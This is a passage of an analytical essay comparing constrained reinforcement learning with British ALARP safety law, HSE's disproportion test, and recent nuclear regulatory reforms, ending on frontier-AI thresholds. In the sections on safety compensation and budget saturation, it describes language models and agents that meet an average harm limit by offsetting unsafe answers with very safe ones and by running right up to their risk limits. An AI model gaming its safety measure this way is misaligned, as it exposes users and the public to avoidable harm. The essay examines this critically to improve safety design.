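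A harm score can be negative, unlike a number of deaths. Zero separates safe answers from unsafe ones, and very safe answers score far below it. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, show that very safe answers can therefore offset unsafe ones, which they call "safety compensation". In their example, one answer scores −10 and another +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although half its answers are unsafe. If it gave a second answer that scored +5, the average would be zero and the model would still meet the limit, with two of its three answers unsafe.

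The effect also appeared in training. Peng and colleagues started with a language model whose average harm score was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. They then replaced each harm score C with max(C, 0), so that a very safe answer counts as zero and cannot offset an unsafe one. In the example, the two scores become 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 breaks the limit. Training with the new scores reduced the number of unsafe answers.

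A fleet can offset risky days with safe ones, but a day without risk adds zero to the total. In a language model, a firm refusal of a dangerous request can lower the total, which makes room for an unsafe answer to someone else. An agent that uses its whole budget will use that room wherever it gains the most helpfulness.

### No margin for error

An agent on its limit has no room for mistakes in measuring its risk. If training brings the estimated cost exactly to the limit d, and the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the true cost will exceed d about half the time.

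An average over several training runs can be within the limit even when many of the runs exceed it. Milosevic and colleagues report that one agent on PointGoal had an average cost of 23.3 ± 11.4, against a limit of 25. If 11.4 is the standard deviation across runs and the runs follow a bell curve, about 44% of them exceed the limit.

Suppose the company's estimates of the fleet's yearly deaths have a standard error of 0.01. The best mix, with an estimated 0.07 deaths, then has a 50% chance of breaking the limit, while Mode B, with an estimated 0.05, has a chance of about 2%. To be 95% confident of complying, the company must aim for an estimate of about 0.054, which lowers the yearly benefit by about £20k. A standard error of 0.01 is itself optimistic. At 0.07 deaths a year, the company would need about 700 years of records to get an error that small by counting deaths alone, so it would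 have to rely on near misses or models of how accidents happen.

Choosing among several policies makes the problem worse. If the company develops ten policies that each truly cause 0.08 deaths a year, and estimates their risks independently, each has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the limit, but there is an 82% chance that at least one will. Each earns about £976k, while a policy that truly complies can earn at most £964k. If the company picks the most profitable policy that appears to comply, it will therefore tend to pick one whose risk it has underestimated.

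Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address both problems in language models. They point out that Safe RLHF gives no guarantee that the trained model meets its average limit, and that repeated checks on the same data breed overconfidence. Their method first trains against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of harm. It then tests the model on prompts kept back from training, and accepts the model only if

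average harm + t × s / √m ≤ limit

where s is the standard deviation of the harm scores, m is the number of test prompts and t depends on the required confidence. If the model fails, the method returns no model at all.

A margin of this kind covers uncertainty, so it shrinks as the data improve. Using four times as many test prompts halves it. Better data would therefore lead the delivery company to take more risk. If the company halved its standard error to 0.005, it could aim for 0.062 deaths a year instead of 0.054 with the same confidence.

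Estimation is hardest when an agent learns only from recorded data and cannot try out its actions. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) compares six earlier methods of this kind on nine robot tasks. Their costs ranged from zero to 27 times the limit, and each method broke the limit on at least one task. After training on recorded data, the paper's own method tries out cautious settings in the real environment and changes them only while a high estimate of the cost stays within the limit. It met the limit on every task, using between 0% and 90% of the budget.

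### When extra risk gains nothing

Some agents stay below their limits because more risk would not help them. Carer and Abdin (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated spacecraft to photograph a navigation satellite. The agent chooses among 100 viewpoints, each 50 metres from the satellite's centre, and should not come within 30 metres of that centre when moving between them. Errors in navigation and thrust make every transfer uncertain, and the limit applies to the share of transfers that come too close. They trained separate agents for five limits and tested each policy in 1,000 simulated inspections.

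| Permitted violation rate | Actual violation rate | Share of limit used | Surface covered | Fuel used (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.52% | 52% | 98.6% | 10.6 |
| 2% | 0.47% | 24% | 98.7% | 11.5 |
| 5% | 1.90% | 38% | 98.5% | 13.0 |
| 10% | 3.30% | 33% | 97.8% | 15.2 |
| 20% | 13.28% | 66% | 98.3% | 15.4 |

Coverage makes up almost all of the reward, and it hardly changes from row to row. A simple planner that ignored the forbidden zone entered it on 34.6% of transfers and covered 97.9% of the surface, no more than the cautious agents. About ten well-chosen viewpoints cover nearly the whole surface, so a spacecraft can easily avoid the dangerous routes. The limit therefore barely restricts reward here, and the boundary theorem gives no reason to expect the agents to reach the limit.

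Training had also stopped short of the optimum. In one run with a 2% limit, the penalty on violations settled near 0.38 even though the average violation rate had stayed below the limit since about a third of the way through training. At an optimum, complementary slackness allows a positive penalty only when the whole budget is used. The tests may also explain part of the gap, because they left out the random exploration that counted towards the limit during training.

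Saturation is therefore common but far from universal. Lagrangian agents usually finish close to a limit that restricts their reward, and can end up on either side of it. Agents leave more of the budget unused when their training method is more cautious, when they learn from recorded data, or when safety and reward barely conflict. But unused budget does not mean an agent is as safe as it could reasonably be. The inspection agent with the 20% limit left a third of its budget unused, yet entered the forbidden zone about 25 times as often as the agent with the 1% limit. It also used 45% more fuel and covered no more of the satellite.

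## What the duty to reduce risk requires

The ALARP duty depends on what counts as "reasonably practicable". The leading explanation of that phrase comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about a rock fall in a coal mine.

### *Edwards v National Coal Board*

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when a large mass of rock fell from the side wall and killed him. The wall was hard fireclay, and nobody had lined or propped it. It contained a hidden defect, a slippery fossilised tree that did not bind with the material around it.

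The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner's only defence for failing to do so was to prove that avoiding the failure was not reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board argued that the wall had seemed strong, and that if it had to line this road it would have to line every road in every mine, which would cost far too much. The argument failed because the Board needed to support only the roads that required it, and it had not worked out which those were or weighed the danger against the trouble of supporting them.

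In a passage that HSE quotes to its inspectors, Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so that the risk is "insignificant" by comparison. Asquith added that the owner must make this calculation before the accident.

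The owner has to prove that the sacrifice was disproportionate to the reduction in risk, so missing evidence counts against the owner. An owner that never estimated how much a precaution would reduce the risk will struggle to prove this.

Asquith spoke of the whole risk, whereas HSE compares the sacrifice with the part of the risk that the precaution would remove. The difference matters when a precaution removes only a little of a large risk. HSE's version fits the fleet example, where each safer mode avoids some expected deaths and gives up some benefit.

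### Reasonable practicability in the 1974 Act

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applied the idea to employers generally. Section 2 obliges them to ensure the safety of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 3 imposes a similar duty towards other people their work affects. Breach of either duty is a crime, and section 40 requires the accused to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

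The statutory phrase, often shortened to SFAIRP, describes how far an employer must go to reduce risk, and ALARP describes the level of risk that remains afterwards. HSE applies the same tests to both, although prosecutors must use whichever term appears in the legislation. Some regulations use the ALARP wording. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of British pipeline operators, quotes one that requires operators of high-hazard pipelines to have arrangements for keeping the risk of a major accident "as low as is reasonably practicable".

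An employer can breach the duty without anyone being hurt. HSE cites a 1993 judgment against the trustees of the Science Museum, in which the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger. The delivery company therefore could not defend mode A by pointing to a clean safety record. With 0.10 expected deaths a year, it has a better than one in three chance of going ten years without a death.

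### Three regions of risk

*Edwards* sets no upper limit on risk. If every available precaution were expensive enough, an operator could use the judgment to defend a very dangerous activity. The upper limit came from nuclear regulation. Sir Frank Layfield, who conducted the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE published them in 1988. After another inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, it issued a revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992). HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the guidelines to workplace risks in general.

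The scheme has three regions. The figures are yearly risks of death for one person.

| Region | Workers | Members of the public | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The operator must reduce the risk or stop, except in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The activity may continue if the operator has taken every reasonably practicable precaution |
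| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | The regulator does not usually press for more, but the duty continues |

"Tolerable" has a narrower meaning here than "acceptable". HSE explains that tolerating a risk means living with it for its benefits while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible.

These limits protect individuals, whereas the fleet's limit of 0.07 expected deaths a year applies to everyone's risk combined. If the fleet endangers 700 members of the public equally, 0.07 deaths a year gives each of them a risk of 1 in 10,000, at the top of the tolerable region. If it endangers 70,000 people equally, each has a risk of 1 in a million, at the bottom. HSE's major-hazards division tells its inspectors to consider both kinds of risk. Under the HSE guidance *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an operator must take a precaution if it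 is reasonably practicable given either the risk to individuals or the risk of large accidents. A CMDP that limits only total deaths could therefore miss a precaution that the law requires for a few highly exposed people.

HSE proposed a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of it happening is greater than 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE presents all these figures as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense.

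The upper limits on individual risk rarely affect anyone. According to HSE, the yearly risk of a fatal accident in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 13,000 for workers in farming, forestry and related industries, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. Both were far below the limit of 1 in 1,000, so nearly all the risk reduction required in these industries came from the ALARP duty.

HSE was explicit that an employer may not simply stay at the upper limit. For hazards such as radiation and asbestos, it said that the regulator fixes a level of exposure that nobody may exceed, and each employer must then reduce exposure to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. The best policy in a CMDP, by contrast, stays at the limit whenever the limit restricts its reward.

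The duty also applies to risks below the lower boundary of 1 in a million. HSE would not usually demand further action on these broadly acceptable risks, but it states that duty-holders must still reduce risks wherever this is reasonably practicable.

HSE explains the scheme as a combination of principles. In the unacceptable region it relies mainly on equity, meaning that everyone is entitled to a certain level of protection whatever the benefits to others. Below that region, it relies mainly on comparing benefits with sacrifices, with a bias towards safety. Established good practice supplements both. A CMDP has a counterpart to equity, because no amount of reward can justify breaching the limit, but none to the comparison, because it gives no value to reducing risk below the limit.

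### Weighing risk against sacrifice

HSE counts the cost of installing, operating and maintaining a precaution as sacrifice, along with any continuing production losses. It also counts losses from a temporary shutdown, but expects the duty-holder to keep them small, for instance by doing the work during planned maintenance. A precaution can therefore be reasonably practicable during a scheduled shutdown even if it would not justify a separate one.

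Several restrictions keep the figure down. HSE counts only what is necessary to carry out the precaution, with no "gold plating", and subtracts any savings from it. Delayed production does not count as lost. If an offshore platform stops work for a week, the oil stays in the field, so the operator may count interest on the delayed income and some extra running expenses, but not the value of the oil. Similarly, if a slower mode makes the fleet deliver a parcel a day late but the company still earns its fee, the fee does not count as a sacrifice.

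Losses to other people do not count as sacrifice. HSE gives the example of members of the public, so the company could not count its customers' irritation at slower deliveries unless that irritation reduced its own income. The designer of a learning problem may reasonably include customers' convenience in the reward, but would have to remove it before using the reward to measure the company's sacrifice.

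HSE also disregards the duty-holder's ability to pay, citing fairness between competitors, and it disregards the financial viability of a particular project for the same reason. Suppose the delivery company owes its bank £700k a year. Mode D, which brings in £660k, would bankrupt it, while a rival without debts could run D at a profit. The sacrifice in moving from C to D is £200k a year for both companies, so the test has the same result for both.

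When assessing how much a precaution reduces risk, the duty-holder must account for any danger it moves elsewhere. If the precaution shifts the same hazard onto other people, HSE subtracts the added risk from the benefit. HSE gives the example of a fan that protects workers by blowing fumes outside, where the public breathes them. If the company sent its vans along quiet residential streets to avoid crashes on main roads, it would have to subtract the extra danger to people in those streets.

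### The disproportion factor

Analysts turn *Edwards* into arithmetic by comparing the price per expected death avoided with the ALARP price, κV. In the calculation that UKOPA describes, a duty-holder may refuse a measure with a yearly sacrifice of S only if:

S / (expected deaths before − expected deaths after) > κV

The main official figures for κ come from HSE's evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors start from these figures and that its major-hazards inspectors use similar rules of thumb. The major-hazards guidance also gives figures for the two ends of the tolerable region.

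| Setting | Situation | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sizewell B evidence | Risks to workers | Up to 3 |
| Sizewell B evidence | Low risks to the public | 2 |
| Sizewell B evidence | High risks to the public | 10 |
| Major-hazards guidance | Risks close to broadly acceptable | At least 1, possibly at least 2 |
| Major-hazards guidance | Risks at the unacceptable boundary | At least 10 |

Between the two ends, HSE leaves the factor to inspectors' professional judgement. UKOPA recommends a single factor of 10 for pipelines unless an operator has already established its own.

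Like ONR, HSE has no formula for the factor. Duty-holders must argue for a factor based on all the circumstances, and may look at what others have used for similar hazards. But HSE maintains that the factor should rise with the risk. It cites Lord Justice Tucker's remark in *Edwards* that the greater the risk, the less weight the "factor of cost" should have. It also argues that a higher factor partly makes up for errors in the estimates, which can cause more unexpected deaths when the risk is high.

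Tucker's remark does not strictly require κ to rise with the risk. If a precaution halves a risk, doubling the original risk doubles the precaution's valued benefit, so the same sacrifice carries half as much weight relative to that benefit even when κ is fixed. HSE's reading, in which κ does rise, goes further than the remark requires, and HSE acknowledges that no authoritative case has considered the question.

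If the factor rises with risk, the duty is most demanding near the upper limit. With V at £2m, the fleet's ALARP price would be £20m per expected death at a factor of 10 and £4m at a factor of 2. The step from C to D, at £10m, would therefore be compulsory at a factor of 10 but not at a factor of 2. As an operator becomes safer, the price of each further reduction rises and the price it must be willing to pay falls, so the duty stops requiring further reductions sooner than it would with a fixed factor.

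Even with a large factor, a company may not have to spend much when an accident is very unlikely. In a worked example, HSE considers a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for another 25 years, so the expected number of deaths over that time is 0.005. At 2003 values, eliminating the deaths and injuries would be worth about £9,300, so with a factor of 10 the company might have to spend about £93,000.

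A result near the threshold gives a duty-holder little protection. HSE warns that estimates in these calculations can be wrong by a factor of three or more. If the error could be that large, a sacrifice that exceeds the permitted disproportion by less than that factor is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure, unless the calculation already used the most cautious values. Moving from C to D would require the fleet to sacrifice five times the value of the benefit, which is about 1.7 times the permitted maximum of three. If the fleet's accident estimates could be three times too low, the company would have a weak case for refusing D.

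### The value of preventing a fatality

Most official values for preventing a death come from transport policy. In 2001 HSE used about £1m, the transport department's figure for road safety schemes. This means that an average person would pay about £10 to lower their own chance of death by one in 100,000. HSE distinguishes this figure from the value of an identified person's life and from compensation for a death. It doubled the figure for deaths from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid them.

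The current figure is higher. Transport Scotland's table *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives £2,411,659 per person killed, though its figures are actually in 2023 prices. For a fatal collision, about two thirds of the casualty-related total is for pain, grief and suffering, and nearly all the rest is for lost output. UKOPA reaches a similar value by raising HSE's 2001 figure of £1m in line with retail prices. This gives about £2.5m in 2025, which UKOPA treats as a minimum.

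The fleet's V of £2m is therefore slightly low. Using £2.4m and keeping the factor of 3 would raise the ALARP price from £6m to about £7.2m. That is still above the £4m for the step from B to C and below the £10m for the step from C to D, so neither result changes. Uncertainty about κ matters much more than uncertainty about V, because the official factors range from 1 to 10 while recent values of V differ by only a few per cent.

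Benefits and sacrifices in future years also need adjusting. HSE allows a discount rate of no more than 1.5% a year for safety benefits, and requires at least 3.5% for future sacrifices and savings. The gap reflects an assumption that people value safety more as they grow richer, by about 2% a year. At these rates, a pound of safety benefit 25 years from now counts as 69p today, and a pound of sacrifice counts as 42p.

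In a CMDP, these rates correspond to yearly discount factors of about 0.985 for deaths and 0.966 for money. A CMDP usually applies the same discount factor γ to both. An engineer who used 0.966 for both would give deaths far in the future too little weight by HSE's standard. This makes no difference for the fleet, where each year is a separate problem.

### Choosing among several measures

When several options pass the test, meaning that their sacrifice is not grossly disproportionate, HSE requires the duty-holder to take the option, or combination of options, with the lowest residual risk. The duty-holder may not choose a cheaper option that leaves more risk, even if it saves a great deal of money. A CMDP does the reverse, maximising reward among the policies whose risk is low enough.

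The outcome can depend on the starting point. HSE tells its staff to compare each option with the present situation. Suppose the delivery company currently runs the best mix under its limit, which earns £964k a year and causes 0.07 expected deaths.

| Change from the mix | Benefit given up per year | Expected deaths avoided per year | Benefit given up per expected death avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
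| To B | £24k | 0.02 | £1.2m |
| To C | £104k | 0.04 | £2.6m |
| To D | £304k | 0.06 | £5.1m |
| To E (stopped) | £964k | 0.07 | £13.8m |

At an ALARP price of £6m, modes B, C and D all pass. D has the lowest residual risk, so a literal reading of the rule requires the company to adopt it. But the step from C to D gives up £10m per expected death avoided. D passes only because the calculation averages that step with the cheaper reductions before it.

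For a company that already runs B, however, moving to D would mean giving up £280k to avoid 0.04 deaths, or £7m per death, so D fails and C becomes the safest option that passes. Both companies can choose from the same modes, but the one that started with more risk would have to end up with less risk than the other, and would earn £200k a year less.

Testing each further step separately avoids this. Both companies would then move to C, because the step from B to C passes at £4m and the step from C to D fails at £10m. HSE supports this approach in its introduction for new staff, where it describes the test as weighing a risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it further. It also says that inspectors can require another barrier only if adding it would not be grossly disproportionate. A company on the mix could also move to C first, and then treat C as its present situation when it considers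 D. The step-by-step test is the more sensible reading for modes that a company can change freely.

HSE also allows a duty-holder to relax its precautions in response to changed circumstances, but only if the risk remains ALARP. It expects this to be exceptional at major-hazard sites, for example when new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than people thought. Unused room below the upper limit is not a comparable reason for relaxing precautions. A company that moved from B to the mix would gain £1.2m for each additional expected death, and at that price the duty would require it to move back.

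New plant may have no present situation to compare with. In that case, HSE starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as established good practice, and considers whether the operator should do more.

### Cost-benefit analysis and other standards of risk reduction

*ALARP—What does it really mean?* tries to reconcile the ALARP duty with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which justifies a safety measure only if its benefits are at least as great as the sacrifice. That test is equivalent to setting κ at 1. With V at £2m, the fleet would move to B under ordinary cost-benefit analysis and stop there. Under ALARP with a factor of 3, it would continue to C, at a further sacrifice of £80k a year for 0.02 fewer expected deaths.

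The two approaches differ only for measures whose sacrifice is between one and κ times their benefit. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026), a letter from two directors of the rail regulator, describes recent calculations of this kind by Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track. Network Rail used a new analysis tool to respond to accident investigations. After a derailment and a collision with a fallen tree, it decided to manage trackside vegetation better because the safety benefit outweighed the expense. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have given the same answer. After a collision at Salisbury, it decided that changing existing train-protection equipment was not reasonably practicable. It also found that the change would not reduce the risk from poor grip between wheels and rails, which investigators had identified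 in that accident.

Calculations also carry less weight under ALARP. HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument that a risk is ALARP, or as a reason to fall short of good practice.

Radiation protection uses a similar phrase, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations underlie most national rules, adds that decisions should take economic and social factors into account. One of its classic methods chooses the level of protection that minimizes the sum of the cost of protection and the money value of the remaining harm. This method again applies a factor of 1, so it selects B for the fleet. British practice is stricter, because HSE groups ALARA with ALARP and SFAIRP and applies the gross disproportion test to all three.

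Some European product law does not take the producer's expense into account. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and defines this as the furthest reduction that does not adversely affect the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. A manufacturer may therefore reject a safety feature that would make a device less useful to patients, but the definition does not allow it to reject one merely because it is expensive. The standard is not always clear from the wording alone. British regulations on major industrial accidents require operators to take "all measures necessary", which HSE treats as equivalent to ALARP.

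An EU directive of 1989 obliges employers to ensure the safety of workers in every aspect related to their work. The European Commission argued that the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" in Britain's 1974 Act unlawfully weakened this duty. It said the directive excused employers only in narrow circumstances, such as unforeseeable events, and did not let them weigh risk against money. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05), decided in 2007, the European Court of Justice dismissed the case. It held that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not proved that the British wording broke EU law. The United Kingdom kept the phrase, but the Court did not endorse the gross disproportion test.

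## Whether risk should be reduced below a tolerable limit at all

The ALARP duty requires a delivery company on the best mix under its limit to move to mode C, giving up £104k a year. Not everyone thinks the law should require this. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a British government taskforce's report, argues that the duty sometimes works as a "ratchet", requiring ever lower risks even where the gain is negligible. In the United States, one agency has dropped a similar duty for radiation and another proposes to.

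Supporters of letting an operator stop at the limit argue that a well-set limit already balances benefit and harm, and that a fixed number is easier to plan for and check. They also argue that a duty to keep reducing risk leads to heavy spending for little added safety, and that the benefits it sacrifices could have saved lives.

### A limit that already balances benefit and harm

Suppose a regulator knows the fleet's trade-off curve and values each expected death at £2m. Mode B is then best by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so the regulator should set the limit at B's risk, 0.05. An agent that uses the whole budget will run B all year. If the regulator instead uses the ALARP price of £6m, the right limit is 0.03 and the agent will run C. An operator who stops at a limit chosen this way is already doing everything reasonably practicable.

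This works for one fleet, but a regulator usually sets one limit for a whole class of operators. Suppose a second company also causes 0.05 expected deaths a year, and could avoid 0.02 of them by fitting cameras to its vans for £10k a year. The cameras would cost only £0.5m per expected death avoided, but under a limit of 0.05 the company has no reason to buy them. If the regulator tightens the limit to 0.03 for both companies, the first must move to C at £4m per expected death avoided, twice the £2m at which the regulator values preventing a fatality, so no single limit suits both.

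Regulators also base real limits on rougher comparisons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says that in 1991 it set its limit for workers, 5 rem or 50 millisieverts (mSv) a year, so that their risk of fatal cancer from radiation would roughly match the risk of death in other industries. Regulators usually estimate the harm with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Fingleton gives the added risk of a fatal cancer as about 5% per sievert, so a worker who received the full 50 mSv would have about a 1 in 400 chance of eventually dying from that year's dose. HSE's figure for construction was about 1 in 21,000 a year. On today's estimates, the comparison therefore holds only if most workers receive far less than the limit. The limit may be defensible as a maximum, but not as a dose that every worker should receive.

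### Predictable rules

WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares the duty to telling drivers on a road with a 55 mph limit to go as slowly as reasonably achievable. He asks whether that would mean 50, 45 or 25. The NRC also says that an unclear duty makes selective enforcement more likely, and that operators differ widely in how much they will spend to reduce a dose.

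Traffic law has a rule much like the one Nieh describes. Most American states require drivers to go no faster than is reasonable for the conditions, even below the posted limit. Drivers accept some vagueness in this rule because 55 miles per hour is too fast in fog.

Regulators could also make the duty more predictable by publishing a price per expected death avoided. If the delivery company knows that it must take any precaution that costs less than £6m per expected death avoided, it can plan its spending. It still has to estimate how many deaths a precaution would avoid, but a limit on expected deaths requires estimates too, because the fleet causes too few deaths to measure the risk by counting them. A radiation limit is much easier to check, because workers can wear badges that record their doses.

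Fixed numbers also cause problems when they go out of date. Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail test for reactor sites in Britain, based on the number of people living nearby. The law firm acknowledges that fixed benchmarks give developers certainty. Fingleton nevertheless wants the government to revise this test because it does not reflect the safety of modern reactors.

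### Spending with little safety gain

Fingleton's best evidence against the duty comes from individual reactor designs. During the British assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, the designers added fine air filters that reduced emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Some inspectors also challenged the position of the spent fuel pool, and one alternative they raised needed a 230-metre ramp. They accepted the original design after much delay and expense.

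Official targets can have a similar effect. For doses to the public in normal operation, ONR uses a benchmark of 0.02 mSv a year, below which its inspectors need not press for further reductions. It got this figure by dividing a risk of 1 in a million by 5% per sievert. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural and medical sources, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv. In 2006 ONR's guidance lowered its dose benchmarks because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the harm from radiation had hardly changed. Fingleton complains that companies treat the benchmarks as targets they must meet.

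But the disproportion test is itself a rule for when to stop reducing risk. It requires the fleet to go as far as C but no further, because the next step costs £10m per death avoided. It probably would not have required the filters either. If the relevant limit is the public one of 1 mSv a year, the filters reduced each person's dose by at most 0.0001 mSv a year, which lowers the risk of death by 1 in 200 million. With V at £2m, that reduction is worth a penny per person per year. Even with a disproportion factor of 10 and a million people benefiting equally, the duty would not require spending more than £100,000 a year.

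Fingleton largely agrees that the problem is how people apply the duty. He finds that companies and regulators focus on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable", and that most ALARP assessments contain no cost-benefit calculation. Companies often add a precaution because they expect it to be easier than arguing with the regulator. When the Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue about earthquake protection for a new building, it saved about £94m and nine months.

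The objection still has force, because a stopping rule is of little use if nobody has a reason to invoke it. The Adam Smith Institute's *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?*, which calls for abolishing ALARP, points out that regulators take the blame if an approved design fails but do not pay for the changes they request. The burden of proof adds to the pressure for more precautions, since a company that refuses one has to show that it was right. These are good reasons to require calculations and publish a price, but they do not show that a company should ignore cheap precautions once it is under the limit.

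### Lives lost through forgone benefits

A safety measure can lead to deaths if it delays or prevents something useful. Fingleton estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could produce about 12 terawatt hours of electricity a year. Generating the same amount from gas would emit 4.8 million tonnes of carbon and pollute the air. Regulators cannot consider these harms when they judge a single precaution, so Fingleton wants the government to consider them when deciding how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

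The argument shows that the calculation should include the deaths a safety measure causes as well as those it prevents. Suppose the fleet delivers medicines, and the slower deliveries in mode C would cause 0.01 extra deaths a year among patients. Moving from B to C would then avoid only 0.01 deaths a year overall. This would cost £8m per death avoided, which is above the ALARP price, so the company should stop at B. It still has no good reason to run the best mix, because moving from the mix to B costs only £1.2m per death avoided.

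### The British reforms

In November 2025, Fingleton's taskforce recommended that ministers direct regulators to presume that risks at or below the broadly acceptable level are ALARP, unless there are strong and compelling reasons to think otherwise. It had considered a "safe harbour", a fixed level at which the law would deem a risk to be ALARP, but decided against it. Under this recommendation, the duty would still apply in full to an operator just below the tolerability limit.

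Such a presumption could still excuse a company from cheap precautions when a small risk falls on many people. With 70,000 people equally exposed, the fleet's best mix is already at the broadly acceptable level, so it would count as ALARP under a similar rule for transport, even though moving to C would avoid 0.04 deaths a year at a cost of £2.6m per death avoided.

The taskforce also recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate". It quoted Lord Mance's description of gross disproportion, in a Supreme Court judgment, as "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding. The new test would cover six matters, including the likelihood and scale of the harm, the expense, and whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity. If courts took "proportionate" to mean a factor of 1, the fleet would stop at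 B instead of C. But the taskforce didn't say how much weight each matter should have, so the results of its test could be as hard to predict as those of the present one.

According to Minhinick's *Building our nuclear nation*, the government published its response on 13 March 2026 and accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. However, it may keep the "grossly disproportionate" test, since Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government will define the phrase in legislation. Ministers also told the UK Parliament that an independent panel would review the tolerability framework. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026) discusses how much the reforms as a whole could weaken regulatory independence.

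A think tank found that by September only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress, and that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late (Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). ONR has consulted on new assessment principles and expected to publish them in December 2026 (nuclear-news, 2026, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*). As of November, the government still planned to finish the whole overhaul by the end of 2027 (Bradstock, 2026, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*).

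### The American proposal

On 23 May 2025, President Trump directed the NRC by executive order to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". He also directed it to consider "determinate radiation limits". The Department of Energy dropped ALARA from its own rules in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to Pillsbury's *NRC radiation framework revisions*.

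In July 2026, the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its regulations while keeping the existing dose limits. It argues that operators have often reduced very low doses "without a reasonable stopping point". It would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which operators must add protective measures as doses pass set thresholds below the limit. These measures are meant to prevent anyone from exceeding the limit, whereas ALARA requires reductions for their own sake.

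The NRC also considered relying on limits alone, but rejected the idea because it would require a dose below which radiation causes no cancer, and scientists have not established one. The NRC cites an analysis suggesting that any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of the yearly limit for workers. The NRC therefore accepts that doses within the limit may do harm, even though it wants to abolish ALARA.

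The NRC has quantified savings of only about $9.5m a year for the whole industry. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example threshold for deciding whether a further reduction is worth its cost. A person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or the same total spread over several people. On the linear model, this is about $10m per expected death. At that price, an extra 1,800 person-rem a year would cancel these savings, which could happen if 18,000 workers each received an extra 0.1 rem, a fiftieth of their limit. The NRC expects other benefits that it could not quantify.

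Much therefore depends on whether doses would rise. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, told WXXI News that companies would lose an incentive to keep up the practices that protect workers and the public. The Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation* (2026) quotes an industry representative who denies that companies would "let everything run up to the limits". The NRC agrees with the industry, partly because work in high-radiation areas is slower and more expensive.

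A reinforcement learning agent has no such incentives unless its designers include them in the reward. If they leave out the cost of working near the limit, or if that cost is small compared with the gain, the agent will go to the limit. It will also skip any precaution that lowers its total reward even slightly, however many deaths it would prevent. The industry's assurance may be right about nuclear companies, but designers cannot rely on it for software.

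The NRC took comments on its proposed rule until 31 August 2026, and the rule could take effect early in 2027. A separate final rule, which the NRC published in November under the same executive order, concerns disputes over licences, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

### Thresholds for frontier AI

Companies that develop the most capable AI systems mostly use capability thresholds instead of limits on risk. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the company must add particular safeguards. The 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds for now because risk estimates are too unreliable.

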